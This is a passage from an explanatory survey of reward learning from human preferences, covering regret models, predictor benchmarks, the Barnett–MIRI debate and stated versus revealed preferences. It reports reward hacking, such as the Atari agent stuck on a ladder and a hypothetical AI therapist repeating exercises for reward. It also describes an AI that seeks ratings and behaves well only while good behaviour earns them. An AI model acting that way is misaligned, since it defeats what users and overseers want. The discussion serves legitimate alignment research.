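The improvement came from using a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of the range, not from the range alone. This estimate penalises answers that score well by one standard and badly by the other. It cut the preference for harmful answers by almost half compared with the standard predictor, but was two percentage points worse at judging helpfulness.

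Pessimism works well against jailbreaks because a refusal is a safe alternative. It helps less with the Pell Grant, where mentioning the grant and leaving it out each suit some users but not others, so developers still have to decide whose needs come first.

The collector could also ask for ratings, which do reveal the average value people place on an option if they report their own accurately. But raters use scales differently, and those who want to influence the AI can exaggerate. Fitting separate scores for each group avoids some of these problems, but only if the collector knows which groups matter and has recorded who belongs to them.

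### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The standard method assumes that raters comparing clips of behaviour add up the rewards in each clip and tend to prefer the larger total, a rule called partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available, better describes how people judge.

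A person might compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad happens in it, but most people would prefer the second.

In a world without chance events, the regret of a clip is

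$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V* is the value of a situation: the total reward that the best possible behaviour could still earn from there. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts out safe, with a value of 0, and loses nothing during the clip, but ends in a situation worth −100. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts in a situation worth −5, since a scrape is the best it can hope for. It loses 5 points and ends up safe, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

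Knox and colleagues also asked whether a developer with unlimited comparisons could recover the rater's goals. They proved that if the comparisons follow regret, the developer can find a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the rater's own. If the comparisons follow partial return, this can fail in several situations.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behaviour is best when a task can take a longer or shorter time to finish. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a door. Adding two points to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the robot now gains a point per step, so it does best by never reaching the door. The comparisons fit both reward functions equally well, but only the first describes what the rater wants.

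Recovery can also fail when raters never make mistakes, since their choices then show which clip they prefer but not by how much. It can fail when clips are a single step long, too, because choices between them don't show how much the rater cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones.

To test which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues collected human judgements of clips from a delivery game played on a grid. Regret predicted the judgements better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it produced behaviour that better served the game's goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that judgements in a similar game also leaned towards regret, though good decisions are unusually easy to recognise on a grid.

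Switching to the regret model has drawbacks. To calculate regret, the developer must know the best possible behaviour, which depends on the reward function they are trying to learn, so in practice they have to approximate it. The model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions and will prefer them to lucky ones. For example, they would give a poor mark to someone who buys a lottery ticket, even if it wins. This assumption fails for the founder, who gave a thumbs-up to advice that did not have low regret.

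Developers who keep the standard method may still end up with an AI that chooses well. If people judge by regret, a predictor that assumes partial return learns the optimal advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in any situation and negative for every other action, by however much worse that action is. An AI that treats these scores as rewards still chooses the best actions, because it can't score higher than zero.

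Small errors in the predictor can be dangerous. If it gives slightly positive scores to a series of actions that ends where it began, the AI can keep collecting points by repeating the series. Knox and colleagues recommend picking the action with the highest score at each step, without adding up future scores, which removes the incentive to repeat the series.

Language models are often trained in roughly this way. The predictor scores one answer at a time, and training favours the answers with the highest scores. This is a sensible use of raters' judgements if they judge each answer partly by where it will lead the conversation, although Knox and colleagues point out that developers did not justify the method this way. The AI still depends on the raters' foresight, because it does not itself account for what comes later.

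### Treating means as ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or dislikes them and eats them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

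A predictor that can't tell these cases apart may give a high score to a step towards a goal, as if the step were worth having for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues describe the mixture as

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where *r* is the reward that a situation provides in itself, *V* is its value counting what it can lead to, and *r̂* is the score that the predictor learns. The number β runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the predictor confuses the two. This sounds harmless, since an AI that gets credit for useful steps should reach the goal sooner. Marklund and colleagues prove that it can instead produce the worst possible behaviour.

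Their example has three places: a waiting area worth 0 points per step, a halfway point worth −1, and a goal worth a large number, say 100. An agent that tries to leave the waiting area takes 100 steps on average to succeed. It then passes through the halfway point, reaches the goal and returns to the waiting area. It can also stay at the halfway point for any number of steps.

Suppose the predictor has learned every reward correctly except that it gives the halfway point a reward of 5, a twentieth of what the goal is worth.

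| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the halfway point | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the learned score stays at the halfway point and loses a point at every step, the lowest possible average. Even a learned score of 1 there would have kept it in place. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion leads to the same outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

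The standard way of fitting the scores can cause this kind of confusion. Suppose a rater compares two clips that each show a single step from the same starting point. The clips differ only in where the step leads, so the rater chooses the place with the better prospects. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way, then with enough such comparisons the learned score becomes the value of each place plus a constant. Longer clips produce a score that mixes reward and value.

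When raters look ahead, a predictor trained on their judgements can learn either value or the optimal advantage. Value measures how promising a situation is, so the halfway point gets a high score at every step the agent spends there. Advantage measures whether an action is good, so staying there gets a negative score because moving on would be better. An AI can safely treat an exact advantage as a reward, but not an exact value.

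Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The predictor rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion such as handwashing, first for a minute and then for longer. A predictor trained on therapists' judgements of transcripts might reward each short period of resistance. The AI gets no further reward once a patient is cured and stops coming, so it could score best by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever. The developer could correct this once someone noticed, but the AI might then start repeating another intermediate step.

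The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-place example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and some step towards it is easy to repeat. Ordinary chatbot training mostly lacks the second condition, because each answer receives one score and the next prompt comes from a fixed collection. The risk is greater for an AI that earns rewards throughout a long task. If the founder approved of every improvement to a loan application because a loan would keep her company in business, such an AI might keep improving the application and never send it.

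One repair is to change the assumption about how people choose. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a model in which raters add up the rewards in a clip and then add the value of the situation where it ends. The developer fits a reward function and a value function to the comparisons, and trains the AI only on the reward function. This could also help when raters are wrong about what leads to what, because their mistaken expectations would end up in the value function.

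Data that separates the two is hard to get. Single steps from the same starting point show only the raters' view of the future, so the collector needs more varied and usually longer clips. Van Roy warns that comparing long clips may take too much human effort in complex settings. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the separation can ever be perfect, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to keep the agent at the halfway point.

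Van Roy also suggests that an AI could keep learning while it works and ask before acting when it is unsure what someone wants. The founder could easily explain that she wants the loan only to keep the company going. But the AI would ask only if it recognised that it was unsure, and it would have no reason to ask if its predictor confidently rewarded better loan applications.

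## Testing the predictor, and what a good score shows

Developers test a preference predictor on held-out comparisons, which they did not use to train it. Its accuracy is the percentage of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Guessing would get 50%. Perfect accuracy is usually impossible because raters disagree with one another.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

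Suppose 100 founders read two reviews of a business plan, one that praises it and one that warns that the cash will run out. The warning is preferred by 75 founders and the praise by 25. A predictor that has no information about who is judging must give the same answer for all 100, so it can match at most 75% of the single votes. If it already scores 72%, it can gain at most three percentage points by learning more from the reviews.

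The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of the ceilings for its comparisons. If raters split 90 to 10 on half the comparisons and 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling is again 75%.

A developer can report a higher figure by scoring the predictor against the majority's verdict. A predictor that picks the warning is then right every time, even though a quarter of the founders disagree. The highest possible accuracy on single votes rises only if the predictor has information about the rater. If the 25 who preferred the praise were the only first-time founders, a predictor given each founder's experience could get every vote right.

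Small panels can make the ceiling look higher than it is. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters for each pair, and on average 74.1% of them side with the panel's majority. But a majority of five is always at least three, and if all five raters chose at random, 69% of them would side with the majority on average. Much of the apparent agreement could therefore be chance.

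A stricter check is to split the raters into two random halves and see whether the two majorities agree. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) applies this check to clips of computer-generated speech. For clips from four commercial systems, individual listeners sided with a clear majority 76.4% of the time, but the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. For a dataset with more audible faults, the figures were 88.7% and 81%. Listeners agree about faults, so the ceiling on a predictor's score falls as the faults disappear. If the same is true of text, predictors will score lower as AI answers improve, even if the predictors themselves haven't got worse.

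Disagreement also remains in subjects with professional standards. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains comparisons between answers to legal questions, and a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs found about 80% agreement.

### Benchmarks for correctness and for taste

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that lets researchers compare predictors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is one of the most widely used for reward models. It has 1,865 cases on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). In most of them, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would get 25%. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a score of 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest among the conventional reward models it compares.

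RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores differences in style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the same Skywork model scores 92.8%, and that a version trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 96.0%. Style still misleads weaker models. A reward model trained for the paper got only 42.4% of the hard cases right, which is worse than guessing.

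RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench measure correctness. A high score shows that a model can recognise a correct proof or a safe reply, but not that it can predict which of two good answers a particular person would prefer. Two newer benchmarks test that kind of prediction more directly.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, took four answers to the same question that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, they had a language model write a prompt that only that answer suited. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from a pair 69.97% of the time. The best score for picking the right answer from all four was 49.27%. The models made these errors even though the prompts described what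 the user wanted.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer met those wants and the other avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash also got the highest score in any subject, 75.94%, on the pairs it had written.

The table compares the Skywork model's scores on the four benchmarks.

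| Benchmark | What makes an answer right | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | It is more accurate, whatever its style | 92.8% | 50% |
| *RewardBench 2* | It is better than three faulty answers | 84.1% | About 25% |
| Pairs by Zhou and Li | It suits the request in the prompt | 68.0% | 50% |
| Pairs by Ma and colleagues | It meets one user's wants | 67–72% | 50% |

In the main test by Ma and colleagues, the reward models were given no information about who was asking. They could still beat guessing because people's wants overlap, and because human checkers found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, rating them about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9 for the chosen ones. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made the scores worse. Scores recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list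 of likely wants. Information about the user can therefore help, but ordinary reward models can't make good use of it on their own.

Reward models also predict real votes better on questions of correctness than on questions of taste. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models on votes from an online arena, where users compare the answers of different AI models. On general questions, the better reward model predicted the winner 74.2% of the time and the other 59.6%. On mathematics, where a user can often check the answer, the figures were 87.5% and 70.8%.

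The most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best AI. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the answers they led to. When they used each model to pick the best of 16 answers, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they used each model to train an AI, it was 0.37. With only six models, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

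### New people, new answers

If the same people appear in the training and test data, a predictor may do well by learning their habits. Raj (2026) avoided this in the workshop paper *PEBS* by training a reward model on PRISM preferences from 1,113 people and testing it on 278 others. The model correctly predicted 64.00% of the new people's choices. A model from the same family, about a fourteenth the size, scored only about three percentage points lower.

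Nobody can say how close 64% is to the highest possible score, because PRISM participants each rated answers in their own conversations and no panel judged the same pair. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person often gave quite different scores to nearly identical exchanges, which suggests that part of the remaining 36% is noise.

Raj also tried to account for differences in how people use the rating scale. Fitting a separate adjustment for each person reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58% but left the accuracy on pairs unchanged, because stretching or shifting someone's scores doesn't change which answer they rank higher. Demographic groups were a poor substitute for information about the individual. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear effect on the adjustments, and it explained less than 2% of the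 variation in one of them.

A predictor can also score well on a held-out test by learning the wrong thing. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of PRISM, and did the same with a newer dataset, Community Alignment. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five, so they could compare the model's predictions for the same pair with and without training on it.

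On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple features such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written the answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but could distinguish their writing styles. They learned to favour the language models that people usually liked, and often predicted the wrong choice when someone preferred an answer from an unpopular one.

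This shortcut helps in a held-out test because the same 21 models wrote the test's answers, but it would be little use for judging a new AI with a different style. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that accuracy on unseen pairs from Community Alignment was much lower for people with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so an average over the whole dataset would hide how poorly the predictor worked for them.

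Simple features can also explain much of why judgements are predictable. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models on an Anthropic dataset of comparisons. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating preferred from rejected answers scores 1. All ten models scored below 0.74 when they used only the text. The best reached 0.84 after the researchers added the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. A developer would need to know whether the raters cared about those features or the features merely tended to accompany what they liked.

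### Moral verdicts, experimental choices and individuals

Researchers have also built predictors of judgements about things other than chatbot answers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2021) describes Delphi, a model that predicts whether Americans would call an action right or wrong. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. It predicts that people would approve of helping a friend, but not of helping a friend spread fake news.

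The 2021 preprint reported that human checkers agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts, a score now mainly of historical interest. The journal version found that Delphi handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but that its verdicts showed little knowledge of other cultures and reproduced social biases. The cultural gap is to be expected in a predictor of American judgements, and the biases could have come from its raters.

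Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) trained Centaur to predict choices in psychological experiments, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. It can use a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so the ceiling for predictors that ignore who is choosing doesn't apply to it.

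Critics object that accurate predictions don't show that Centaur works like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people typically manage about seven. This matters for learning values because a model can predict someone's choices without representing the beliefs and aims behind them. Its predictions may then fail when the person's situation changes but their aims stay the same.

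In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it predict how each person would answer a long social survey. The model got about 69% of the answers right. Even when a predictor knows who is answering, that person's own inconsistency limits its accuracy, and the participants repeated only about 81% of their own answers two weeks later. The model was therefore about 85% as accurate as the participants were consistent.

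### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In a 2023 post about GPT-4, Matthew Barnett drew a conclusion about alignment from this kind of success. He argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected *value specification* to be hard. By value specification he meant writing down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does.

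One of Barnett's examples was Yudkowsky's story of someone who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should survive. Another was a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 rarely makes such mistakes. It usually does what people mean and gives sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett argued that developers could soon ask a model like it whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the function they needed.

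He claimed only that one part of the alignment problem, which people had once considered both hard and important, had turned out to be easier than they feared. Developers would still have to make an AI pursue what the function rated as good, and superintelligent AI would bring further problems.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have difficulty predicting what a person would give a thumbs-up. He considered it hard to give an AI the right preferences. Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to phoning a random stranger and asking what is good. People have always been able to do that, and it doesn't make an AI care about the stranger's answer.

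Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI expected AIs to fail at understanding human values, and that he had explicitly denied it in his post. An AI could understand values perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer. He considered it new that developers could query a system and use its answers. He also pointed to an older text, probably by Yudkowsky, which said that a function giving the true value of any state of the universe would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence. This supports Barnett's claim that MIRI once considered such a function important. But the function in that text would capture the complete truth about human values, while Barnett was claiming only that a system could match an ordinary person's judgement. A year later, he stood by the argument but regretted wording it carelessly, which had made it easy to misread.

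### Why beliefs may be easier to correct than preferences

Some of Barnett's critics argued that feedback from the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong preferences. If an AI has mistaken ideas about chemistry, its predictions will fail, and the reasoning that corrects those ideas will also help it elsewhere. But an AI can be just as good at chemistry without caring about people, so learning chemistry won't make it care about them.

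Other readers replied that developers choose what training penalises. If developers penalise cruelty as consistently as errors in chemistry, the AI should learn to avoid both. Training also becomes more detailed as the AI improves, so an AI that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions, much as a robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk smoothly.

The critics answered that training depends only on behaviour. Suppose one AI wants to help the founder, while another wants a good rating and has worked out that helping her will get one. They would give the same answers during training and receive the same corrections. They would behave differently only when helping her was no longer the way to get a good rating. The readers have a point about behaviour that developers can observe and judge, but they don't explain how to tell these two AIs apart beforehand.

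### Ordinary cases and extreme ones

Soares thought that Barnett's examples, such as knowing whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, were too easy. He wrote that the hard part of specifying values is finding something that remains good when a powerful AI pursues it as far as it can. Another commenter said that GPT-4's answers are still a proxy for what people will give a thumbs-up.

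Barnett thought this standard was too high. He didn't see why MIRI's researchers put more hope in enhancing human intelligence if an AI with ordinary human moral judgement would still cause a catastrophe, since enhanced humans wouldn't automatically have superhuman moral judgement either. He asked Soares to name something that people could do but AI models couldn't do by about 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to arrive at anything like coherent extrapolated volition by themselves, though he thought the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

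A held-out accuracy score shows whether a model's judgements match people's on cases like those in the test, so it can settle the part of this dispute that concerns ordinary cases. The 2026 results support Barnett where an answer can be plainly right or wrong. They support him less where tastes differ, since the best scores there are around 70% to 76%. Part of that shortfall may be due to noise. Even a perfect score would not refute the main objections of Yudkowsky and Soares, because neither claimed that human judgements were too complicated to predict.

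A predictor's accuracy score cannot show what an AI trained on it will care about, because the AI is a separate system. To find out, researchers would have to study the AI itself, including in situations where good behaviour no longer earns a good rating.

Harder test cases can help with extreme situations, but only if raters can judge them. Even then, an AI that searches for high scores will find answers the predictor overrates more often than it would by chance. If the predictor overrates one answer in a thousand, its accuracy will barely drop, but a thorough search may find that answer.

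Accuracy also can't show whether the raters judged in their own interest. Suppose a developer trains a predictor on the founder's ratings from the first four months and tests it on her ratings from the next four. She gives praise a thumbs-up throughout, and the predictor gets every rating right. In month nine, her company runs out of money. The held-out ratings contain the same mistake as the training data, so the predictor is marked correct when it repeats that mistake.

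## Checking what people say against what they choose

The founder made the same mistake in her later ratings, so researchers couldn't use them to detect it. A better check is to compare what people say they want with what they choose when the choice has consequences for them. For example, researchers could ask the founder what kind of reviewer she prefers and then see which one she pays for with her own money.

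The question and the choice have to concern the same thing. If someone says she prefers an honest reviewer, but the honest reviewer costs twice as much as the other one, choosing the other one may only show that she is short of money.

### Approving of a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of 182 to 451 Americans each. Participants answered questions about situations in which a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or pedestrians.

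In the first survey, 76% of participants said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

The third survey asked people to imagine riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to call it moral for the car to sacrifice its passengers. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would do this, the median answer was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but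 only 33 as one they would buy.

A predictor trained on the moral verdicts would learn to give a high score to a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people. Even if it predicted those verdicts perfectly, a carmaker that followed it would build a car that the same people said they didn't want. Requiring such cars by law might not help. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the switch to a safer technology.

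The two answers are consistent, because someone can sincerely want everyone to follow a rule and also want an exception for themselves. Suppose eleven people are equally likely to be the passenger or any of the ten pedestrians. Each has a 1 in 11 chance of dying in the crash if every car sacrifices its passenger, and a 10 in 11 chance if every car protects its passenger, so all eleven should want cars to sacrifice the passenger. But a buyer decides only how their own car behaves, and in that car they are always the passenger. Before collecting any data, a developer has to decide whether the predictor should learn the rule people want for everyone or the car they want for themselves.

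The purchase figures in these surveys are also answers to a question, so they don't show what people would do. Nobody bought a car, and participants earned 25 cents whatever they said.

### What people say they would pay

Research on prices does compare answers with real transactions. Asking people how much they would pay is easy, but finding out how much they will pay takes a procedure that rewards honesty. In one such procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a participant names the most they would pay for a mug, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount they named, they have to buy the mug at that price. Otherwise they can't buy it.

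Suppose the mug is worth $10 to the participant. If they say $14 and the researcher draws a price of $13, they pay $13 and lose $3. If they say $6 and the researcher draws $7, they miss the chance to buy the mug for $3 less than it is worth to them. The amount they name decides whether they buy but never affects the price, so they do best by saying $10.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay and what they really would pay. The stated amounts were 21% higher on average, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites another review, by Foster and Burrows, in which the median gap was 39%.

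If people exaggerated equally for everything, it would do little harm to a predictor that only ranks things. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people exaggerate more for expensive products and for specialty goods. Suppose someone says they would pay $110 for a coat and $120 for a camera lens, but exaggerates by 10% for the coat and 50% for the lens. They would really pay $100 for the coat and $80 for the lens, so a predictor trained on their answers would rank the two the wrong way round.

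Researchers can also have people choose repeatedly among products with different features and prices, then work out from the choices how much each person would pay. This resembles shopping, and many marketing experts expected it to be more accurate than a direct question. Schmidt and Bijmolt found instead that the bias was about ten percentage points larger with such indirect methods, although *Anchors on prices* describes the general finding as the opposite. Either way, comparisons with nothing at stake can still be biased. Most comparisons that train reward models are of this kind, since raters seldom have to act on the answer they prefer.

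People can also understate their preferences. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* reports an experiment in which people bid more money to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bids were real than when they were hypothetical. A developer therefore can't correct stated values by cutting them all by a fifth, because people may overstate how much they want pleasant things and understate how much they want to avoid unpleasant ones.

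### Answers under social pressure

The price studies mostly involve people who misjudge what they would do. People may also know what they want and hide it. The economist Timur Kuran examines this in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the rewards and penalties from others against the discomfort of pretending. Each person's pretence adds to the pressure on everyone else, so an unpopular government can look secure for years. Once a few people speak out, others find it safer to follow, and the government's apparent support can collapse within weeks, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

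A list experiment can measure preference falsification by letting people answer without revealing their own view. Timothy Frye and colleagues used one in Russia in early 2015 to test whether Vladimir Putin's high approval ratings were real. They gave some respondents a list of political leaders and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Others received the same list with Putin added. If the first group supported 1.1 leaders on average and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.8 would mean that about 80% supported Putin.

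Estimated real support was also about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Frye and colleagues concluded that the ratings largely reflected what Russians thought. A predictor trained on the direct answers would therefore have overestimated support only modestly, even on a subject where people had an obvious reason to lie. The result doesn't show how much people falsify their answers on other subjects or in other countries.

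Checking what people say against what they choose works only if they can choose in private. Someone who praises a leader out of fear may also attend the leader's rallies, so watching what they do won't necessarily reveal a hidden preference.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI answers

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what PRISM participants said they wanted from an AI with how they rated its answers. Before their conversations, participants had scored the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. The researchers analysed 1,396 people's scores for seven of these attributes and the 29,347 ratings those people gave to answers to their opening prompts.

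Length, which the survey had never mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those longer by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Answers containing phrases of refusal or reminders that the writer was an AI scored about two points lower.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The result depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. The table shows the three methods, using factuality as an example. The last column shows how many more rating points, in standardised units, people gave for an attribute when they ranked it as a higher priority, averaged over all seven attributes.

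| Measure | How it works for factuality | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts numbers and capitalised words | 0.08, not distinguishable from zero |
| Weighted mix of features | Combines twelve text features according to how well they predict whether people find an answer factual | 0.42 |
| Model profile | Takes other participants' average view of how factual the model's answers are | 0.93 |

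Counting numbers and capitalised words is a poor way to measure factuality. The count was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer, although they did find longer answers more factual. A researcher who used only the first method might therefore wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want. The stronger result for model profiles suggests that people often reward what they say they value, provided that researchers measure it as people perceive it.

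General quality doesn't fully explain the result, though people who valued factuality might have preferred better models, which other participants also found more factual. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average link fell from 0.93 to −0.06. The profiles may still have an advantage because they average many people's views, which reduces noise.

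A match between priorities and perceptions doesn't show that people get what they asked for. The founder asks for honesty and gives high marks to the reviewer that seems honest to her. If other users have the same impression, her ratings will match her priorities under the profile method, even though the reviewer has never mentioned the cash.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less credit for length in other conversations, including later ones. Their priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this. A developer who wants to know how long an answer should be would learn more by asking about length than about helpfulness.

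Information about individuals barely improved predictions. A model trained on other participants' ratings put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding a person's own comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information. A more flexible model with no personal information gained 1.11 points. Adding the stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions, and adding demographic information made them worse.

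People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but about six conversations each were too few to estimate any one person's tastes. When Chen and colleagues estimated those tastes from each half of a person's conversations, the two estimates were almost uncorrelated. Simulations showed that this would happen even if the differences between people were real. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of what a developer could learn from several years of someone's history.

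Chen and colleagues compare people's judgements about AI in general with their judgements about particular answers. They call the ratings of answers revealed preferences, but participants gave up nothing by rating an answer highly.

### Telling an AI or showing it

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran an experiment with money at stake. 267 people in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, which offered different prizes with different probabilities. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar cases, and could see their earlier choices as they wrote. Afterwards they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs.

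One randomly drawn lottery determined each participant's bonus. That lottery could come from any of four sets, and an AI had made the choice in three of them, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's first 13 choices and another copy the instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly.

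| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The AI got 65% right without any information about the person. Instructions raised that by six percentage points and earlier choices by nine. Two earlier choices helped as much as the instructions, as long as they weren't ones that nearly everyone answers the same way. A standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices got 75%, so the language model wasn't unusually good at learning from them.

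Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of putting a preference into words. Claude's instructions did almost as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey the information, but Claude got it by studying the choices. Its instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants'. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it got 71%, no better than the participants had.

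Instructions worked least well for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility, which the first section introduced. Suppose someone prefers a certain $12 to an 80% chance of $16. If an outcome of nothing has a utility of zero, then

$$U(12) > 0.8\,U(16) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.25\,U(12) > 0.2\,U(16)$$

The right-hand side divides both probabilities by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should also prefer a 25% chance of $12 to a 20% chance of $16. Many people switch to the larger prize, perhaps because certainty has a special appeal, which is missing from the second case. Ellis and Huang looked for four such reversals in each participant's first set of choices. Each reversal was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the AI given the instructions, but only 2.6 for the AI given the choices. A person whose attitude to risk changes with the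 situation has more to explain in their instructions, while their choices already reflect those changes.

The results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants were poor at telling which group they were in. When asked which AI should choose for them, 56% of those for whom one AI was more accurate picked that one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

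Ellis and Huang found personal information more valuable than Chen and colleagues did, but the two studies had different starting points. The 65% came from an AI that knew nothing about the participant, while Chen and colleagues started with a model trained on many other people's ratings, which is harder to beat. Lotteries also differ in only a few ways, so a handful of choices can reveal a person's attitude to risk, whereas answers to open questions differ in many more ways.

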